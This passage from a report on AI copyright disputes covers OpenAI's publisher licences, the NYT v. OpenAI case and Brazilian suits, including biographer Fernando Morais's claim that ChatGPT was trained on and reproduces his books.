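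In the American litigation, too, OpenAI's many licences had not settled whether it needed permission at all when the two sides presented their arguments to the judge in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

### Other Brazilian claims and deals

Folha's agreement does not seem to have led many other publishers to sign licences with OpenAI, since the totals given by CJR and Tobitt barely changed between December 2025 and October 2026. Those totals are approximate, so there could have been a few more Brazilian deals. Publishers may also have signed with other AI companies or kept their contracts private.

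Legal action in Brazil has continued with Folha's suit against Perplexity, the November order against Meta, and a suit against OpenAI that the biographer Fernando Morais filed in São Paulo in August. Morais alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on his books without permission and that the chatbot reproduces them, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Brazilian Author Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Use of Copyrighted Works* (2026). He gave specific examples of the alleged copying and asked for an injunction and compensation. He called it plagiarism in TV Cultura's *Era um plágio* (2026).

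Morais's case could give a São Paulo judge another chance to decide whether training requires permission. He also claims moral damages, which cover harm other than financial loss. Brazilian authors keep certain personal rights, such as the right to be named on their work, even after they sell the economic rights to a publisher. Morais can therefore bring a claim himself over missing credit, whatever rights his publishers hold.
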